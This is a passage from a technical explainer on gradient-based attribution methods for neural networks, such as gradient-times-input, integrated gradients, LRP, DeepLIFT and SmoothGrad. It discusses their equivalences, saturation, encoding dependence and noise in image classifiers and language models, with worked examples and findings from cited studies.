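Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They trained three well-known classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases, and compared the maps from the two methods. The accuracy below is the share of photographs whose correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes.

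| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases | Difference between the maps with biases | Difference between the maps without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

For an ordinary classifier, gradient-times-input is a poor substitute for integrated gradients. If the network has no biases, the two methods produce practically identical maps, and the small remaining differences come from approximating the integral. Removing the biases reduced accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points, but Hesse and colleagues do not guarantee that other networks would lose as little and advise testing this first.

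They also replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with blurred ones and recorded how high the class score stayed. On AlexNet without biases, gradient-times-input scored 7.38, the same as integrated gradients computed from 128 gradients. The raw gradient scored 3.87, hardly better than the 3.81 for a random ranking. The test favours methods that estimate contribution, because it measures the effect of removing pixels. On another of their four measures, the raw gradient did slightly better than gradient-times-input.

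### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its share $r_j$ among the units below it, in proportion to what each of them fed into its sum. In the variant called ε-LRP, the rule is

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} w_{ji'}\,x_{i'} + b_j$$

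where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit i to unit j, $x_i$ is the output of unit i, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the rule gives the same result as gradient-times-input in a ReLU network when ε is negligible, even though it does not use derivatives. For an active unit, $z_j$ is the unit's output. Suppose the unit's share $r_j$ equals this output times the derivative of the class score with respect to it. The output then cancels, leaving $x_i$ times a sum of weights multiplied by derivatives. By the chain rule, this sum is the derivative of the class score with respect to $x_i$. The same argument applies at each layer down to the pixels. Inactive units have an output of zero and receive no share.

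This equivalence also holds for networks with biases, as long as the denominator includes them. ε-LRP then assigns the biases' share to no pixel, so the sum of its pixel scores differs from the network's output by the same amount as the sum for gradient-times-input.

Gradient-times-input and ε-LRP are no longer equivalent when a network uses activation functions other than ReLU. Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP amounts to gradient-times-input with the slope of each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1. For a tanh unit with an input of 2, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48. For a sigmoid unit with an input of 0.01, the slope is 0.25, but the output is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50. They found that ε-LRP produced no meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid units, because a few features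 received nearly all the relevance.

### Blank pixels and borrowed edges

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives zero wherever the input is zero. If black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background leaves the ball blank, however much the network relied on it. Smilkov and colleagues raised this example against the method. Integrated gradients has the same problem with a baseline of zero, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out. Strictly speaking, zero is correct for the ball, since replacing its black pixels with black changes nothing, but it will mislead a viewer who wants to know why the network recognised a ball. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as a confusion between "important to the model" and "not equal to zero".

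Multiplying the gradient by the input also copies the photograph into the map. Shrikumar and colleagues presented this method as a substantial improvement on raw gradients. Smilkov and colleagues agreed that the maps look simpler and sharper, but warned that the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge between black and white can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

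An extreme case is a network that measures brightness by adding up all pixel values. Its gradient is 1 everywhere, so the raw map is a uniform grey, while the gradient-times-input map is the photograph itself. This map is accurate, because each pixel contributes its own value to the total, but someone who saw the outline of a dog in it might conclude that the network detects dogs. A recognisable object in a gradient-times-input map is therefore weak evidence about the network. The presence of the input image in the map also complicates tests that replace a network's weights with random numbers.

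### The same predictions with different maps

The product depends on the numbers used to represent a colour, so changing those numbers changes the map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on images with black as 0 and white as 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, making black −1 and white 0, and made a second network for these images by adjusting only the first layer's biases.

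Suppose a unit gives a pixel a weight of 2 and has no bias. A light pixel with a value of 0.9 contributes 1.8 to the unit's sum. After the shift, the pixel's value is −0.1 and it contributes −0.2, but a new bias of 2 brings the sum back to 1.8. The two networks therefore give identical outputs for every image, with an accuracy of 98.3%, and have identical gradients.

The raw gradient maps were the same for both networks, but the gradient-times-input maps differed. The black background must be blank in the first encoding, and the white strokes must be blank in the second. Applying SmoothGrad to gradient-times-input did not remove the difference. Integrated gradients also gave different maps with a baseline of zero, but gave identical maps with a black image as the baseline, because the value for black shifted with the other pixel values.

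Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a pattern of checkered boxes instead of a constant. The boxes appeared in the maps of gradient-times-input and of integrated gradients, even with the black baseline. Finally, they calculated the shift that would make the map of one particular digit show a hand-drawn cat. The cat appeared even though they limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. They concluded that a method is reliable only if its maps stay the same when such a shift leaves the predictions unchanged.

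A defender can reply that zero is a choice of baseline. Ancona and colleagues, who describe gradient-times-input as using this baseline implicitly, call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". In the first encoding the map estimates the effect of painting each pixel black, and in the second the effect of painting it white. These are different questions, so the answers should differ. Someone who wants the same answer in both encodings can name the baseline and use

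$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

with black as $\bar{x}$ each time. If the baseline undergoes the same shift as the image, the shift cancels. This works for the checkered boxes and the cat too.

The reply works only if the user knows how the data were prepared. Kindermans and colleagues accept that undoing the shift would have fixed many of the methods, but object that this corrects for one known transformation. They also point out that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit but might miss a similar distortion in a map for sound or text.

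Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map with one number per input can in general be complete and also stay the same throughout each linear piece of the network. On each piece, a network with D inputs is described by D weights and a constant. The raw gradient map shows the weights and omits the constant, so shifting the encoding doesn't change the map, but the map can't account for the output. Kindermans and colleagues in effect judged methods that measure contribution by a standard that suits sensitivity. Their experiment still gives a good reason not to interpret a gradient-times-input map without knowing which colour is encoded as zero.

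### Letters and words

A network that reads DNA usually receives each position of the sequence as four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three. Multiplying the gradient by this input therefore keeps the derivative for the letter present and discards the rest. This gives one value per position, but it hides how a different letter would have affected the output.

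The meaning of zero is ambiguous here as well. The four numbers always add up to 1, so adding 5 to all four weights at a position and subtracting 5 from the bias does not change a linear model's output for any real sequence. But that position's contribution rises by 5, whichever letter is there. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the average of the four weights first, which makes zero represent an average letter.

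Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token by a long list of numbers called its embedding. Gradient-times-input multiplies every number in the embedding by its derivative and adds up the products, which yields one value per token:

$$R_t = \sum_d e_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{t,d}}$$

Here $e_{t,d}$ is the d-th number in the embedding of token t, and $S$ is the output under study, such as the score or log-probability of the next token. Positive and negative products can cancel, so a token with the embedding (0.5, −1) and the gradient (2, 1) receives 1 − 1 = 0, even though the output is sensitive to both numbers. The sum estimates how $S$ would change if the embedding were replaced by zeros, but usually no real word has an all-zero embedding.

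Ancona and colleagues used this sum on a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods they tested gave equivalent results because the network was nearly linear, meaning that each word counted for or against the film almost independently of its context.

### How the method fares on language models

Current language models are transformers, which multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input. Doubling the input therefore need not double the output, even without biases, so the contributions may not sum to the output as they do in a ReLU network without biases.

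When a function multiplies its inputs together, the gradient-times-input total is too large. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), each input gets a score of 1, so the total is 2, but the output is 1. Hesse and colleagues proved that whenever doubling the input quadruples the output, as it does here, gradient-times-input is twice integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Many language models contain gated layers, which multiply two weighted sums of the same input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) simplifies these layers so that only the multiplication remains, then halves the gradient that passes through them.

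Division can make the products of gradient and input add up to zero. For example, a step called layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by its standard deviation. The lists (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1, −1). Since scaling the input leaves the result unchanged, the products for this step add up to zero, whatever its output is. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies layer normalisation as a particularly severe source of error. It also identifies attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, using weights computed from those tokens. It proposes treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants during the backward pass, then applying gradient-times-input as usual. The result leaves out any influence a token has through the attention weights themselves.

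Later researchers call this remedy CP-LRP. A newer variant, AttnLRP, also propagates relevance through the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP is also gradient-times-input with a modified gradient. Researchers now apply the idea inside the model as well as to input tokens. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes one such method, RelP, and cites evidence that it finds individual units with a causal effect on a language model's output.

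The unmodified method now serves mostly as a low-compute baseline for newer methods, as in *Noiser* (2025) and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect weak results from it. Masking a token is a large change to the input, and where the log-probability is curved, the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of that change.

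Modified versions of gradient-times-input, such as CP-LRP and AttnLRP, seem to do better than the original. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a language model produced a wrong token. The researchers masked the input tokens in order of attributed importance until the model no longer preferred the wrong one. With a standard gradient method, this took 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7% of the cases, while CP-LRP and AttnLRP succeeded in all of them. The difference is only two cases, and the standard method may have been the raw gradient, so this is weak evidence of how much worse gradient-times-input itself performs.

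The modifications do not settle the matter either. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared both variants, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, with the measured effect of leaving out one token at a time. On short sentences from film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, even though AttnLRP takes more of the network into account. On full-length reviews, both correlations were close to 0.25. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* also found that explanation quality varied between families of language models, for reasons still unknown.

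Some differences between methods may come from the tests used to compare them. In one common type of test, a token's attribution determines the probability that the token stays in the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average attributions therefore keeps more of the text, which can affect its result even if it ranks the tokens no better.

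## Why can an important feature receive a gradient of zero?

An important feature receives a gradient of zero when small changes to it no longer affect the output, which researchers call saturation. For example, the one-ReLU network $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ is saturated at the input (1, 1). The unit is inactive there, so the output is 1 and both derivatives are 0. The raw gradient and gradient-times-input maps are therefore blank, even though changing both inputs to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

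Integrated gradients avoids the problem in this example by averaging the gradient along a line from a baseline to the input. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both derivatives are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Each input therefore receives a contribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the output.

The raw gradient is correctly zero at (1, 1), because it measures sensitivity and no tiny change to either input affects the output there. Integrated gradients also gives both inputs zero if the baseline is (1, 0), where the output is already 1. But a viewer who takes a dark area of the map to mean that the network ignored that part of the photograph can still be misled.

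### Either feature, or both

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that removing one feature at a time also fails at (1, 1). With $x_1$ set to 0, the output is still 1, because $x_2$ is enough on its own. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested a similar case on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the full output. Most of the methods tested marked both patches, but this is weak evidence in their favour because some of them, such as guided backpropagation, also marked a patch that had no effect on the output.

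An important feature can also receive a gradient of zero when the output depends on two features together. For example, at (2, 1), the function $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ equals the smaller input, $x_2$, so its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0. Yet setting $x_1$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) also assigns zero to $x_1$, because $x_2$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1).

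Shrikumar and colleagues designed their method, DeepLIFT, for such cases. It runs the network on both a reference input and the actual input, then uses the differences between the two runs. Its simpler version, the Rescale rule, replaces the slope of each activation function with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. In the network with one ReLU unit, the sum entering the unit falls from 1 to −1 between the reference (0, 0) and the actual input, and the unit's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, although the slope at the actual input is 0, so the rule assigns each input a contribution of 0.5. A second version, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately, which also solves the problem with the minimum.

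| Method | Contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1) | Contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Removing one input at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

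### A missed pattern in DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) showed that gradient-times-input can miss a necessary feature in a trained network. They generated 200-letter DNA sequences. Positive sequences contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and negative sequences contained only one of them. The trained network ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one about 91% of the time. For a correctly classified positive sequence, DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores, but gradient-times-input missed GATA.

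The paper shows this for a single sequence and doesn't report how often it happened. Saturation in the narrow sense may not be the cause, because the hidden layers used PReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of setting them to 0. The researchers also took the gradient before the final softmax, so a softmax output near 0 or 1 can't explain the result.

A follow-up experiment in the 2017 paper suggests that the need for both patterns was at least part of the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues again trained a network to detect whether two patterns were both present. Gradient-times-input occasionally missed one of them, as did integrated gradients and the Rescale version of DeepLIFT. Using RevealCancel in the last part of the network corrected the misses. The methods rank in the same order here as they do for the minimum in the table.

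### Where flat regions come from

A flat region can arise in three places:

- **Inactive ReLUs.** Their slope is exactly 0, although the fact that a unit is inactive may be what produced the output, as at (1, 1).
- **Sigmoid and tanh units.** A sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Both curves flatten towards their ends. At an input of 5, a sigmoid has an output of 0.993 and a slope of only 0.0066. Many networks use sigmoids as gates, which multiply another quantity to control how much of it passes through. A fully open gate can be essential to the output and still have almost no gradient.
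- **A confident final softmax.** It shrinks the gradient of the probability but not that of the class score.

Using the class score instead of the probability removes only the effect of the final softmax. Inactive ReLUs and flat gates come earlier in the network, so they affect the heatmaps of both the score and the probability.

The choice of output matters for DeepLIFT as well. Suppose the score is $x_1 + x_2$, a sigmoid turns it into a probability, and the reference is (0, 0). At (100, 0), the probability rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and the first input contributes all of that 0.5 increase. At (100, 100), the probability is still almost exactly 1, so the contributions of the two inputs add up to the same 0.5, although each input contributes 100 to the score.

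### Networks built to saturate

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several networks by hand, so the features that determined each output were known in advance. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and uses sigmoid gates and tanh units to update a memory. One of Hao's networks checks whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in the right order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. It counts letters in steps of tanh(u), for a value of u that Hao chose. In the string "accb", only the "a" and the "b" matter.

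Hao raised u from 0.6 to 64 without changing any of the network's classifications. At u = 8, where the slope of tanh is about 0.0000005, gradient-times-input gave every letter a score of zero. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64, but its maps for u = 8, 16 and 64 looked different even though the three networks were nearly identical.

Another network predicts the next closing bracket in a string of brackets. Its tanh units are so saturated that the raw gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients were all zero everywhere. Exact integrated gradients cannot all be zero if the input and the baseline have different scores. If the scores did differ here, the numerical approximation probably skipped a very short, steep stretch of the line between them.

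Hao also measured how often saturation led to blank maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. As Hao opened its gates further, from a value of 0.982 to almost exactly 1, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%. The share of strings in which LRP gave only zeros to an opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's rose from 0.2% to 99.8%. Hao hypothesizes that the count in the memory gets closer to zero after such a stretch, which leaves LRP with nothing to distribute. Gradient-times-input worked as expected on this task, so the result is not evidence against it.

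Hao's networks show that a network can solve its task perfectly and still produce blank maps, but not how often this happens in trained networks, whose units may be much less saturated.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggested in 2017 that DeepLIFT could be especially useful for recurrent networks such as LSTMs, because their units saturate. But when Ancona and colleagues tried the Rescale version on LSTMs, it gave no meaningful results. LSTM gates multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so the contributions no longer add up to the change in the output.

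### Can SmoothGrad recover the missing feature?

Some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies may land where the network still responds. At (1, 1), a noisy copy has derivatives of 1 if its two values add up to less than 1, and derivatives of 0 otherwise. If each input receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The averaged derivative for each input is therefore the probability that the sum falls below 1:

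$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t.

| Noise level σ | Averaged derivative at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.24 |

So SmoothGrad can recover part of the signal, but how much depends on σ. With σ = 0.2 and 50 noisy copies, the average would still be exactly zero about 99 times out of 100. As σ increases, the average gets closer to 0.5 but never reaches it, and the noise becomes much larger than the inputs. The formula also gives the averaged derivative for $x_1$ in the example with the minimum, because the noise has to close a gap of the same size.

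The recovery is weaker further inside the flat region. At (3, 3), the averaged derivative is only 0.0002 even with σ = 1, while integrated gradients from (0, 0) still gives each input a contribution of 0.5.

Noise also helps less when a feature covers many pixels. Suppose the output stops responding once the average of 100 pixels exceeds 0.5, and all 100 pixels have the value 1. If we add noise with σ = 0.5 to each pixel, it largely cancels in the average, which has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The average would have to fall by ten standard deviations for the gradient to become nonzero, which practically never happens.

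### Saturation in language models

Transformers contain a softmax in every attention step, so softmaxes remain even when we use the next token's score instead of its probability. For each token, the model compares a list of numbers called a query with the keys of other tokens to get one attention score per token. A softmax then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If one weight is 0.999, its derivative with respect to its own attention score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, even though a large change to the key could shift the attention to another token.

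*AtP* (2024) shows the consequences for attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if one internal activation took its value from another prompt. The estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation, much as gradient-times-input does with a baseline. Attribution patching ranked many components far too low, especially keys and queries. The paper's correction calculates the change in the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the remaining steps, which greatly reduced the number of missed components.

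Attention scores can have tiny gradients even when no weight is close to 1. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight of token j, $a_j$ its attention score, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output z with respect to the weight. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\left(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\right)$$

If all the tokens that receive attention carry the same information, their values of g are equal and the bracket is zero. Lowering attention to one token raises attention to the others, which supply the same information in its place. This is the same kind of redundancy as at (1, 1). *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this effect attention self-repair.

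*Matryoshka attribution* cites a stronger claim by Edin and colleagues (2026) that saturation of the attention softmax is a major reason why gradient-based attribution fails in language models. They propose using a flatter softmax during the backward pass.

The number of affected components is harder to estimate. Using a fixed threshold, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flagged 7.0% of the components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B because estimates based on the gradient alone looked unreliable for them. Adding a second-order correction for these components reduced the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1% respectively. The test detects curvature of any kind, not just saturation, and the three models are small by current standards.

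Attributions to input tokens also provide some indirect evidence. *GrAInS* (2025) compared the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients in language models and in models that also process images, and found integrated gradients the most reliable. Saturation would explain this result, but the comparison did not measure saturation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* notes that integrated gradients can also be close to zero if most of the line from the baseline to the input runs through flat regions.

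### Saturation in image classifiers

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) provides direct evidence from photographs. The researchers multiplied all pixel values in 30 random ImageNet photographs by a number α, which they raised from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). In GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, the probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, in most cases at about α = 0.2. The class scores levelled off too, so the final softmax was not the only cause. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that gradients saturate only after a network has learned a feature well, which would explain why an accurate network can have this problem.

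Saturation seems to be less common in simpler tasks. On MNIST digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient-times-input did about as well as integrated gradients and concluded that saturation was uncommon there.

A levelling curve does not mean that every derivative is zero. The slope of the curve at α = 1 is

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the sum of all the gradient-times-input contributions. This sum can be close to zero because large positive and negative contributions cancel.

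Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found saturation in the class scores of three classifiers. They split the line from a baseline of zero to the photograph where the score had completed 90% of its change. On average over 2,500 photographs, this point came 28% of the way along the line for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. For Inception-v3, the flat part after this point accounted for only 10% of the change in the score, but its map was about 2.5 times as large overall, ignoring sign, as the map from the steep part.

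In a photograph classifier, saturation tends to produce a misleading map rather than a blank one, especially since the display rescales small derivatives to make them visible. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, GoogLeNet recognised a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the bright pixels in the gradient map lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. The gradient may still have described the effect of tiny changes accurately, but it was a poor guide to what the network needed to recognise the camera.

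Miglani and colleagues also tested the two parts of the line by removing the highest-ranked pixels first, then the lowest-ranked first, and measuring the gap between the class scores, where a wider gap means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.28 for the steep part and 0.16 for the flat part, and the other two classifiers showed the same pattern. The test may favour the steep part somewhat, because removing a pixel meant setting it to zero, which moves the image towards the baseline. But the maps from the flat part also looked noisier and changed more when the researchers altered the photograph slightly.

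## Why do raw gradient maps look noisy?

Saturation can leave an important feature dark in a raw gradient map, but the map can also have bright pixels where a viewer sees nothing of interest. In a gazelle map published by Smilkov and colleagues, the bright pixels match the animal only roughly. Some of this visual noise is speckle, meaning that neighbouring pixels have very different derivatives, and some is brightness on the background. Something that causes one kind of noise does not necessarily cause the other.

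Researchers have proposed four explanations for the noise. The derivatives may fluctuate when the image changes too little for anyone to see. Features irrelevant to the task may pass through the network. The architecture may add fine patterns to the gradient. Or the network may really respond to scattered pixels.

### Derivatives that fluctuate

Smilkov and colleagues took one photograph and gradually added faint Gaussian noise to it, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The last image looked the same as the first to a person, and the network classified every image correctly. They tracked the red, green and blue derivatives of a single pixel as fractions of the largest derivative in the whole gradient. These fractions changed considerably, so the brightness of that pixel in the map depended on details of the photograph too faint to see.

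This example shows one pixel in one photograph, and "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" offers the explanation as a conjecture. Its main support is that maps look cleaner when gradients are averaged over noisy copies of the image. The paper acknowledges that averaging might work for another reason, such as random noise affecting the network's response to some textures more than others.

A ReLU network's gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off, so the fluctuation is unsurprising. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how it depends on the number of layers. They began with random-weight networks that take one number and return one number, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed like a random walk, so neighbouring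 inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the derivative at one input gave practically no indication of the derivative at the next, only 0.016 away.

Their explanation uses the paths from input to output. The gradient is a sum of weight products, one for each active path, and when the weights are random, the products for different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs can therefore be correlated only through paths that are active for both. Suppose that each input activates half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. Over L layers, a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of the paths is active for each input and a fraction $(1/4)^L$ for both, so the correlation is

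$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

This gives about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

The correlation falls more slowly with depth in residual networks. Their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer for every input. In the simplest version, each layer doubles the variance of the gradient, with equal contributions from the skip connection and the units. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs grows only by a factor of 1.5, because the units' contribution is halved as before. The correlation after $L$ layers is therefore $(3/4)^L$. With batch normalisation, it falls roughly in proportion to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where β scales what each layer adds. For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1.

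These results don't directly explain the speckle in a heatmap. The formulas assume that only a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, but two nearly identical photographs activate mostly the same units, so their gradients should be more similar than the formulas predict. The white noise did appear at neighbouring inputs, but in networks with a single input value. Balduzzi and colleagues also found that gradients lose their structure with depth in plain convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and keep more of it in residual networks, but they compared the gradients of different photographs rather than near-copies. The analysis also describes untrained networks, whereas heatmaps normally come from trained ones, and the researchers expected shattering to decrease as a network learns.

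To explain speckle, the conjecture must also assume that the derivatives of neighbouring pixels fluctuate separately. If they always rose and fell together, the map would change from one noisy copy of the image to the next, but each map would look smooth. Speckle can also occur without fluctuation, as in the linear classifier with scattered weights described earlier, whose gradient never changes.

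### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2019) examines why the background appears bright in gradient maps. A ReLU passes any positive sum, whether or not the feature behind it is useful for the task. A patch of grass that produces positive sums in every layer can therefore affect the class score, so its pixels generally have nonzero derivatives.

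Kim and colleagues tested whether a gradient map can highlight something uninformative. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values and trained a small convolutional network on these images. The network reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for one trained on the original images. Its maps consistently showed nonzero derivatives on the patch. Kim and colleagues looked only at the inner 8-by-8 pixels, because the network's 3-by-3 filters also cover real image content at the edge of the patch.

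They concluded that raw maps can be "untruthful", but cautioned that the result does not imply that all the noise in a map comes from irrelevant features. The word "untruthful" is also questionable. The patch is irrelevant to the task, but a nonzero derivative correctly indicates that changing the patch would change this network's score.

Training may not have pushed the network to ignore the patch. Kim and colleagues used the same patch in every image when they measured the total attribution on it. Suppose one of its pixels always has the value 0.3 and a unit gives it a weight of 2. The pixel then adds 0.6 to the unit's sum for every image, and a bias of −0.6 cancels it. A weight of 0 with no bias would give the same training error, so training need not remove the weight of 2. The derivative with respect to the pixel then remains nonzero, even though the pixel has never helped to tell two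 images apart. Something similar may happen in the many photographs that contain regions that vary little, such as a plain sky. A different random patch in each image would be a harder test, because any influence of the patch would then disturb the training.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues measured relevance inside the network. They outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images, then switched off intermediate-layer activations either on the object or on the background. The correct class's lead over its closest rival shrank more when they switched off object activations. Yet judging by eye, background features seemed to pass through the layers about as often as object features, which they left to later work to measure. They also observed that small background gradients in Inception v4, a large photograph classifier, grew from layer to layer on the way down to the pixels.

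Kim and colleagues' remedy, RectGrad, modifies the backward pass. At each unit, it multiplies the activation by the derivative arriving from the layer above, and passes the derivative on only if the product exceeds a threshold. For most of their pictures, they set the threshold so that only the top 2% of units in each layer pass. RectGrad and DeepLIFT put the least attribution on the random patch. But RectGrad's result is not a gradient, so it does not give the effect of a small change to a pixel. With a threshold of zero, it equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, apart from a final step that removes negative values. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when the network's weights were random, but Kim and colleagues argue that higher thresholds avoid this weakness.

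### Patterns from pooling and strides

Speckle can also come from the way a network shrinks an image. Many classifiers use max-pooling, which divides a layer's values into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each. On the backward pass, the whole derivative goes to the position of that largest value. If the derivative is 8 and the window has four positions, the position with the largest value receives 8 and the other three receive 0. Average-pooling, which keeps the mean, would give each position 2.

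Max-pooling also makes the gradient fluctuate. If the two largest values in a window are 5.00 and 4.99, a change too small to see in the photograph can reverse their order and move the entire derivative from one position to the other.

A filter's stride, the number of positions it moves at each step, can leave a regular pattern in the gradient map. A filter three pixels wide with a stride of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each belong to two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 each belong to one. If the filter's weights and the derivatives from the layer above are all 1, the derivatives at pixels 2 to 6 alternate between 1 and 2, even if the image is uniform.

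In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues measured these patterns with a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies form broad patches, and high frequencies form fine detail such as speckle or a checkerboard. In ResNet50, a residual network, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the gradients' high-frequency content. VGG16, an older classifier, gave similar results.

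This is strong evidence that max-pooling contributes to the speckle, since changing the pooling changed the gradient. It also shows that some of the speckle does not depend on what a network has learned, because the network was untrained. It does not show how much of the speckle in a finished map comes from pooling.

Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. They chose the cut-off for each network and attribution method to maximise a faithfulness score, which is based on adding and removing pixels in order of importance. On photographs not used for tuning, the filter raised this score for the raw gradient of ResNet50 from 0.18 to 0.28. Some improvement was to be expected, because the cut-off had been tuned on the same score. On a second measure of faithfulness, not used for tuning, the result fell from 0.40 to 0.39. They attribute this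 to that measure's bias towards high frequencies.

They also argue that the high frequencies carry little information. The gradient predicts how the network's output will respond to a small change in the input, and filtering out the high frequencies hardly increased the prediction error. How much filtering matters depends on the change. The prediction is the sum of each derivative times the change to that input value, so the gradient's fine ups and downs cancel when the change brightens a broad area evenly. With a checkerboard change, only the fine detail counts, and the filtered gradient wrongly predicts almost no effect.

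The filter made less difference for a vision transformer, where Muzellec and colleagues suspect a different cause. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats the explanation that pooling probably causes poor gradient maps in convolutional networks, and includes the filter in its comparison of methods. It relies on the earlier finding, so it does not independently confirm it.

### The sharp corner of the ReLU

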